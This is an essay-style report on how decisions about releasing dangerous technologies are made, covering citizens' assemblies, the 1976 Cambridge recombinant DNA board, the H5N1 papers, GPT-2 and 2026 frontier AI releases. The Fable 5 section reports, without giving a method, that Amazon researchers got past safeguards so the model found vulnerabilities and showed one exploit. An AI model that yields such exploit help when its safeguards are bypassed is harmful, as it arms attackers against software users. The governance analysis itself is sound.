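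Accepting a decision is different from believing the people behind it. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson (2012) ran a field experiment in Sweden in which they randomly varied how groups made a decision. Having taken part themselves was the main reason people regarded a decision as legitimate. This is a problem for supporters of citizens' assemblies as well as for experts, because perhaps 150 people take part in an assembly and the rest of the country has to accept the result for some other reason. In *Position*, which argues that AI should help people deliberate, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite evidence that citizens are more willing to accept unwelcome outcomes if they consider the process fair and inclusive. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would more readily accept a decision to release a dangerous model from experts or from citizens.

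### What citizens do with expert evidence

A South Korean panel in 2017 came closer than most to making a binding decision about a dangerous technology. The government had stopped work on two half-built nuclear reactors and promised to follow the panel's advice on whether to finish them. Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and chose a panel from them that resembled the population. For about a month, 471 people studied material from both sides, then spent three days questioning experts and talking in small groups.

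| | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 0% |

The government resumed construction. The panel also advised reducing the country's use of nuclear power in the long run, which 53.2% of its members supported.

As people made up their minds, support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points and support for abandoning them rose by 13. Members had not simply deferred to the nuclear engineers, since both sides gained, but they had not ignored them either, since the case for finishing gained more. The panel also gave separate answers to questions that a referendum would have merged. One majority favoured finishing these two reactors, and another favoured less nuclear power in future. This is the pattern one would hope to see if people were learning facts and then applying different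 values to them.

Enríquez and colleagues review research on deliberative polls, in which a random sample answers the same questions before and after hearing experts and discussing the issue. Participants become better informed, change their minds in response to evidence, and tend to adopt more moderate positions. Members of opposing parties also come to dislike each other less, and this effect persists.

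These findings count against the claim that deliberation reduces expert truth to opinion, at least as a claim about what people come to believe. If participants treated a toxicologist's statement as one opinion among many, we would have little reason to expect their knowledge to improve. But the quizzes used to measure this improvement usually cover the briefing material, so a higher score shows that participants learned what the organisers told them, whether or not it was true. If a briefing on Heron wrongly stated that nobody could get past its filter, participants who remembered this would score well.

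Enríquez and colleagues also describe habits that could lead a group away from the evidence. People discount facts that conflict with what they already think. They also treat sources that depend on each other as if they were independent. If five specialists had all relied on the developer's summary of Heron's trial, an assembly that heard from them could become much more confident than it should. Organisers can reduce this double counting by telling members where each expert's information came from.

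Agreement within a group is also weak evidence that it has found the truth. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI system that looks for common ground. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the winner of a simulated election. Members criticise that statement, and the system revises it. People endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. This can help a group compromise on the voting age, but if the question were whether Heron could give a graduate significant help with a weapon, a statement that everyone liked could still be false.

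The better-studied exercises mostly ask people what policy they want. To test how well citizens judge determinations, researchers would have to give them technical evidence about a case whose answer the researchers already knew. No AI assembly appears to have done this. A citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 had a closely related task.

### Assemblies and consultations on AI

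In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model to follow and to vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had no expert briefing or live discussion, so the exercise was closer to an elaborate survey than to an assembly. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on the company's own principles.

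Abiri (2026) reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and the model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning. The experiment was not binding, and Anthropic did not mention it in the 79-page constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Abiri complains that the company ignored its own evidence. The results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But they provide little evidence about who should judge dangerous capabilities, because the participants were deciding how a chatbot should behave.

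Meta has gathered larger groups with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore recounts that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in 2022. Two later forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants, who discussed topics such as how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Meta remained free to ignore their views.

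Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements was more closely connected to government. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, explains that organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what the country should do. They then chose 447 people to resemble the population. According to Tang, members met online in groups of about ten, where AI software summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. An idea went forward only if everyone in a group could accept it. Taiwan's legislature passed a law against online fraud that summer. Even a sample matched to the population contains only people willing to answer an unexpected text and give up their time, and they may trust the government more than other people do.

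Participants find it harder to influence policy when no public body has promised to act. The Canadian assemblies described in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about algorithms. Other contributors to the same collection warn that online consultations can attract many participants without giving them real influence.

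Even when a leader promises to act on an assembly's proposals, the government may not carry them out in full. President Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate that he would pass on their proposals without filtering them. They made 149. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post by an advocate of assemblies, claims that the government implemented over 60%, but in 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The share implemented depends heavily on whether one counts weakened versions of proposals.

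### A citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In June 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed using randomly selected citizens to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore and Tang (2026) then proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They published the essay on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic.

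Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments keep racing because each fears the others will not slow down. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose that a company gets the following benefits, depending on its choice and its rival's:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
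|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 6 |

If the probability that the rival slows down is *q*, slowing down is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 6, so the company should slow down when *q* is above 60%. The threshold is hard to reach with several rivals. If four rivals would each slow down with a probability of 85%, and a single defector would spoil the benefit, the chance that all four slow down is 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or about 52%, so the company should race even though each rival is fairly trustworthy.

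On this account, companies need assurance about one another more than coercion. Evaluators could check whether each company kept its word. But Landemore and Tang point out that companies hire the evaluators and define the thresholds themselves, so these checks will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They think the process also needs a witness that every side finds credible.

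The argument holds only if slowing down together is worth more than racing ahead alone. If a company that races while its rival slows down gets 12 instead of 6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and assurance makes no difference. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Some people in government evidently disagree. Austin quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection regulator, who said the country must "win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely".

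Speed is an obvious difficulty. The French convention took about nine months, and if AI's time horizons keep doubling every four months, they would grow nearly fivefold in that time. Landemore concedes that there may not be enough time for a full global deliberation. Her August essay therefore proposes starting with an online consultation run through the companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Live online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and a global one that could amend or replace the draft. An assembly could also set lasting rules in advance, such as how much risk to accept, and leave decisions about individual models to others.

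*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar division. It recommends that assemblies decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and judge whether officials have acted legitimately. Specialists who can work fast would diagnose technical incidents, and in an emergency officials would act within limits that citizens had already set. This division fits the evidence well, because the strongest results from deliberation concern what people want after learning about an issue.

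Asking an assembly how much risk is tolerable also reduces the problem of secrecy, because members can decide how many expected deaths to accept without learning how to make a virus. They would need more detail to judge whether officials had acted properly over a particular model, and some of that information would be classified or useful to attackers. Members could get security clearance, but then the public could not check their reasons, and the assembly would not represent people who could not pass the vetting.

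Whoever briefs the members could also steer the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a rival plan for a council of 100 Americans, who would study AI for three months and then choose among constitutions for AI models. Experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, so the council would learn about AI largely from the people whose power it was meant to check. Landemore's online consultation has a similar weakness, because models owned by the AI companies would summarise what people said. She cites an Economist investigation which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. Members would be more likely to notice a slanted briefing if rival experts had equal time, as in South Korea.

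A vote by 100 people is also an imprecise measure of what the public would think. Even with perfectly random selection, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 could easily come from an evenly divided population. Organisers could require a larger majority or convene several assemblies and see whether they agreed.

It is far from certain that anyone would obey a global assembly. Landemore compares the authority of the document she hopes for to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that ignore it may damage their reputations. She acknowledges that many signatories violate it every day. This kind of influence takes decades to grow, and a decision to slow down might matter for only a few months. According to Austin, President Trump has threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI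 companies that try to slow development, so a company that obeyed the assembly might be punished. The council of 100 would have more power over companies, because they would have to comply to win federal contracts.

Assemblies are also temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics. A political party or a trade union can keep demanding that a government act, but 150 former assembly members can't do much if the government changes its mind. Campaigners are trying to make assemblies a regular part of international decisions on AI. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (March 2025), Patel and Wilson described a global assembly then being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens'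 Track on AI, a campaign launched by several civil society groups, published advice to the United Nations on including citizens in its talks.

### Where polls and deliberation pull apart

Polls suggest that the public wants drastic action, while assemblies tend to recommend moderate measures. Part of the difference comes from learning and discussion, and part from the rules for reaching a decision. Under Taiwan's rule, the most drastic proposals never got beyond a single group. Suppose that 63% of people favour a pause in AI development, as in the poll Austin cites, and that each of the others would block it. If nobody changed their mind, a randomly chosen group of ten would have about a 1% chance (0.63<sup>10</sup>) of containing no opponents. An assembly could therefore reject a policy that most of its members still supported. To find out whether deliberation had changed people's minds,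 organisers would also have to poll them privately before and after.

The two methods also produce different answers about who should decide. People tell pollsters that they trust independent experts, while advocates of assemblies want to give citizens more power. South Korea's panel gave both groups a role, with experts arguing in front of citizens who then made the choice. Survey respondents who must choose between "experts" and "the public" cannot pick this arrangement.

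Deliberation does not necessarily make people less worried about a technology. A majority of the South Korean panel wanted to finish the two reactors, but a majority, not necessarily the same people, also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. Maryland's respondents still supported regulation after hearing that it might slow innovation. An assembly on Heron might approve the filtered version for hospitals but oppose selling the model to everyone, and a poll offering only "pause" or "release" would miss that view.

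## Earlier cases in which scientists judged the dangers of their own work

The South Korean panel was choosing an energy policy and didn't have to work out how dangerous a reactor was. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came much closer to judging a danger in 1976, when they reviewed genetic experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Geneticists had already judged the danger themselves, as influenza researchers and OpenAI later did with their own work.

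### The geneticists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and to have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a toxin gene or a gene from a cancer virus and then escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria.

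Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end this voluntary pause. Five of the organisers, including Berg, reported in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
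| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be much more harmful | Access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A significant disease or ecological disruption is possible | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened host organisms |
| High | The harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts |

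Scientists were to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The scheme resembles AI developers' capability thresholds and safeguards, and it was based on similarly little evidence. The organisers admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Scientists knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and molecular biologists didn't usually study that. They were experts in making the organisms, much as an AI developer's engineers know more about training a model than about how terrorists would use it.

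*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) argues that the Asilomar meeting also suffered from the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned the conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. It could withdraw funding from scientists who broke them, but it had no such power over private companies. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure.

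### The Cambridge review board

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, recounts that when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it advertised a public meeting in a local paper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. A cover story in the weekly *Boston Phoenix* then brought the plan to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often quarrelled with Harvard. At a hearing he asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean conceded some sympathy. In July the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had criticised Asilomar for excluding the public. The council also voted at that meeting to set up a review board, and later extended the halt while the board worked.

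The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He was also uneasy about letting researchers control experiments in which they had a stake.

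He appointed nine residents, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. The city's health commissioner chaired the group and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, but none of the members did laboratory research. Not all the members were detached from the dispute. Scheffler describes one, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

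Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. The board could hire consultants, obtain laboratory plans and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees. Sullivan also asked the universities to send the health commissioner those committees' minutes and let him attend their meetings.

The board's members met twice a week for four months and ran the inquiry like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They questioned experts from both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler reports that the board required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe.

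The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. It declined to rule on the philosophical questions raised by genetic engineering, but insisted that scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves. It also thought its members had an advantage over scientists, because they did not share scientists' sympathy for colleagues who might lose grants.

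The council voted 9–0 to put the recommendations into law. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), institutions had to:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- include a technician and an outside community representative on their safety committees
- use specially weakened bacteria, of a grade called EK2, in every P3 experiment
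- check whether new organisms resisted common antibiotics
- look for escaped organisms in workers' intestines, as far as the technology allowed, and report unusual illnesses

The ordinance banned anything more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. A city committee would inspect laboratories, and the health commissioner could fine those that broke the rules $200 a day and close them.

Meselson, who favoured the research, objected to the EK2 rule. He told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the precautions would be enough for P4 experiments, and that he didn't think the other NIH-funded research sites had such a rule. Daniel Hayes, by then the board's chairman, replied that the NIH might soon let scientists do some P4 work in P3 laboratories, and that the rule would be only a small burden on researchers. The board had taken the rule from a University of Michigan study. Its members had chosen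 among safeguards that specialists had proposed, which is a more realistic task for laypeople than inventing a safeguard in molecular biology.

Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, both praised the board. So did Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar. In a talk printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she said the board's report must surely quiet doubts about whether laypeople could deal with complex technical issues. Wald's praise is the most telling because the board had decided against him. Singer and Meselson might have praised it less if it had banned the research.

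The rules did hinder some research. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Scheffler adds that Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

### How the board's judgement turned out

In March 1977, Singer said there was so far no sign that any experiment had produced a hazardous organism. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that by December the NIH was holding a meeting to consider relaxing its guidelines. The NIH relaxed them over the following years, and the epidemic that critics had feared did not occur. This is better evidence of safety than a clean record under strict rules, because some of the safeguards had been removed. It suggests that scientists and residents had both been more cautious than the danger required, and that the board was right to let the work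 go ahead.

The board might still have been right for incomplete reasons. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Experts also overlooked misuse. If a panel is asked only whether Heron might escape from its developer's servers, it could miss the danger that someone would use Heron to make a weapon.

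Cambridge Day says the supporters of the research had both the data and the more polished argument, so the verdict alone can't show which of the two persuaded the residents on the board. The added conditions suggest, though, that members didn't simply accept the supporters' case.

### Kantrowitz's science court

While Cambridge was arguing about bacteria, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz was promoting a court for scientific disputes. In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, Banks (1980) traces the plan to a 1976 report by a presidential task force, though Kantrowitz had suggested something similar in the 1960s. In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) describes the court's purpose as determining the state of scientific fact when an important and controversial public decision depends on it.

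Each side's case manager would present factual claims at a public hearing and cross-examine the other side's experts, while a neutral referee kept order. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the evidence but had taken no part in the dispute. They would report what was known and what remained uncertain, and their findings would stand only until new evidence appeared. They would not recommend a policy. In Heron's case, they could say whether the uplift trial showed that the model prevented mistakes, but not whether to launch it.

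Physics Today (1976) reported that the task force had not chosen a dispute for a trial run or set a timetable. Kantrowitz thought the first case needed two sides that both wanted a hearing and the chance to cross-examine their opponents. This was hard to arrange, since a side that expects to get its way has little reason to risk a public defeat. No full-scale test took place, and political support faded.

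In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers and power companies who were fighting over a high-voltage line. The farmers wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line at all, as well as about its health effects, and the two sides never agreed on terms. A ruling on health effects alone would have left out much of what the farmers were angry about.

Critics also doubted that judges could separate facts from values. The disagreement over the dioxin rats' livers supports this doubt, because the pathologists had to decide which error to risk before they could report a fact. A science court could have described that choice openly, but its judges would have had no special right to make it.

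In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk proposes a citizen jury, a revised science court without the scientist judges. The rival experts' questions would bring out the assumptions and uncertainties behind each claim. Leaving the decision to citizens avoids the pretence that it is purely scientific. But without scientist judges, who might notice when an expert was bluffing, the jury relies heavily on the opposing experts to do so. The Cambridge board was closer to Pamuk's court than to Kantrowitz's, and it is some evidence that the arrangement can work, at least when capable scientists are willing to argue for each side.

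### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

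The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, read the papers before publication. In December it recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

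At a World Health Organization meeting in February, a group made up largely of influenza specialists favoured full publication. The American board met again in March, with revised papers and more information from the researchers, including Fouchier's clarification that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export of sensitive technology and required him to have a licence, which it granted in April.

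The reversal may have been a sensible response to better evidence, but Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the second meeting to favour publication. The first recommendation had a weakness too, because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the health officials who needed them.

Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause an outbreak, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, since few people could have repeated the work and any who tried might not have been discovered. Attention later shifted from people who might read such papers to the laboratories. In 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, one of which involved H5N1, the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and similar viruses more dangerous. The advisory board's dispute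 had mainly been about misuse, which Cambridge had overlooked while concentrating on accidents.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It based this fear on the quality of the text and on reasoning about possible misuse. No regulator had asked for the delay, and none could have stopped OpenAI from releasing the full model immediately. Some AI researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

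OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. The February version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between these releases, outside researchers studied how the model could be misused. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full version, using about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's full version protected the public much less.

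OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. By that measure, releasing the full model added little danger. OpenAI had also built a detector that was about 95% accurate, but warned that this wasn't enough to rely on alone. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles come from the model and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the model's articles and 495 written by people, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

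The fear of misuse looks premature but not foolish. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its much more capable later models, although none appeared to have gained a large audience as a result. Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave the company some chance to notice misuse before each further release. But OpenAI could not tell from nine uneventful months what people would do with such models once they became better and easier to use.

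### What carries over to AI developers

In each case the people closest to the work noticed the danger early, but this did not make them good at estimating it. Their interests could also affect their judgement even when they were honest. In *Dealing With Experts*, Science for the People argued that many scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so what they stood to gain and lose differed from what most working people did. Staff at AI developers also have careers at stake, and often own shares in the company.

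The biggest difference is who owns the evidence. Geneticists published their methods, and some of the sharpest critics of the research were professors at the same universities who had the training to examine its supporters' claims. An AI developer can keep a model, its test results and its training records secret, and many of the people who could challenge the developer's conclusions work for the company or a rival. GPT-2 was an intermediate case because two students could afford to copy it. Hardly anyone outside a large company could afford to copy a frontier model now. A board like Cambridge's would need a legal right to use the model and read the test records, and money to hire its own specialists.

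The cases also differ in speed. The Cambridge board reported about five months after it was appointed. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4-fold in that time. An AI developer that kept training new models during a review might replace the model being assessed before the board reported. Cambridge avoided this problem by stopping the riskiest experiments while the board worked, and Singer thought the slower pace of research in those years was useful.

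The board also wrote rules for whole classes of experiment, so it did not have to meet again for each new one. The ordinance automatically adopted future changes to the NIH guidelines, but if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower safety level, the city's own committee had to approve the change. Similarly, a law could let AI developers tighten their own thresholds immediately but require a public body's consent to loosen them.

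Companies sometimes accept such rules. Scheffler found that the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its strict ordinance, partly because the political dispute there was over and neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Biogen helped the city extend the rules to industrial production but opposed yearly permit renewals, and the council settled for annual inspections. AI developers might likewise accept clear standards more readily than a new political decision about every model.

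A city's powers would be of limited use against a model like Heron. Cambridge could close a laboratory within its borders, and the people most at risk from an accident lived nearby and could vote for the council. A released model can help an attacker anywhere, so most of its potential victims have no vote where the developer is based. Some geneticists who disliked the Cambridge rules went to work elsewhere, and AI developers could do the same.

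## Four release decisions of 2026

The Cambridge council heard testimony and passed an ordinance before Harvard's riskier experiments went ahead. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Trump administration made four prominent decisions about frontier models, each in days or weeks and without a comparable process. The companies kept two models from the public and released a third that had crossed its developer's highest threshold. The government took the fourth away from people already using it.

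### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April but shared it with organisations that build or run important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

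Anthropic justified the restricted access as a head start for defenders. It said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. An attacker can exploit such a flaw until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers would have started searching at the same time as maintainers, and would have needed to find only one unpatched flaw.

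How much a head start helps depends on how long it lasts. Suppose maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. After nine weeks 39% would remain (0.9<sup>9</sup>), and after 26 weeks 6%. Anthropic could decide when to release its own model, but it could not control when a rival would build one equally good at finding flaws.

Outsiders could check part of this reasoning. Maintainers could confirm the flaws in their own programs, and partners could use the model. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But no test could show that withholding the model would do more good than harm.

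When Anthropic chose its launch partners, it also helped decide whose software would be safer first. The partners are mostly large American technology companies, and none is a hospital, water company or public agency. Hospitals use Microsoft's and Apple's products, so this doesn't mean Anthropic neglected them, but they also rely on specialised programs that none of the partners makes. A company can know its model well without knowing which public services are most exposed, and a government department might have known more about that.

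Julie Guirado's complaint that Anthropic had decided alone therefore applies to the list of partners as well as to the release. Just Security adds that the American government became dependent on a company it was openly at odds with, and puts much of the blame on the government itself. The administration wanted to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier AI and to override state rules, while bills on the subject stalled in committee. Anthropic set priorities for national cyber defence partly because elected officials had not done so.

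On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The company may have changed its mind because the safeguards had improved, or because it wanted to sell the model, and the public record fits either explanation.

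### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was the more heavily safeguarded form of Claude Mythos 5. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually.

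On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw.

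Anthropic accepted that the researchers had found a gap but denied that it was dangerous. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything new.

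Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check the comparison. If it is accurate, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. But the comparison doesn't rule out larger gaps nearby, and an official could reasonably have wanted time to look for them. It also measures Fable 5 only against models already on sale, which Raman and colleagues warned against.

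It is unclear whether the government consulted its own specialists before it acted. O'Brien (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the Commerce Department had effectively banned Mythos 5. That department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

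Anthropic doesn't date those tests. If the researchers had reached their view of the original safeguards before 12 June, the department either overruled them or didn't ask. If they reached it later, the department acted before its own testers had finished. Another possibility is that intelligence agencies drove the decision. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had described the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies as fighting over who should control access to the strongest models. Without the government's account, Anthropic is outsiders' only source for what the centre thought.

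On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The government cleared the less protected model first, which makes sense if it cared more about who was using a model than about how well the filters worked.

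By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often. During the shutdown, Mowshowitz had argued in *AI #173* that nobody could fix the weakness properly, because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. He saw only two options: stop blocking such requests, or remove much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic's filter doesn't refute his general point, because it stopped one particular technique by removing a little of that ability.

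Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Users got a more restrictive product under terms that Anthropic and the government had negotiated in private.

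### How serious a bypass has to be

The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would then need, and how easily people could learn the technique.

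Anthropic's draft did not specify how to combine the scores, and that choice could change the outcome of a case. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 10. One jailbreak adds little to existing tools and works for few tasks, but is easy to find and use, so it scores 1, 2, 8 and 9. A second scores 5 on everything. Adding the scores gives 20 for each, so the two are equally serious. Multiplying them gives 144 and 625, so the second is more than four times as serious.

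Multiplying the scores suits someone who thinks an easy trick is harmless if it unlocks nothing new, while adding them suits someone who fears the trick will soon lead to something worse. Engineers can supply most of the scores, but choosing how to combine them means deciding which mistake to risk. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass added nothing to existing tools, so multiplication would have favoured the company. If the companies wrote the scale without public officials, they would control this choice.

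### An order from an elected government

The government had a better claim to stop Fable 5 than Anthropic had to release it because, in Walzer's terms, citizens had given the government at least some authorisation and Anthropic none. Voters had elected the president and could punish his party at the next election. The directive also rested on national security powers that the company accepted as legal.

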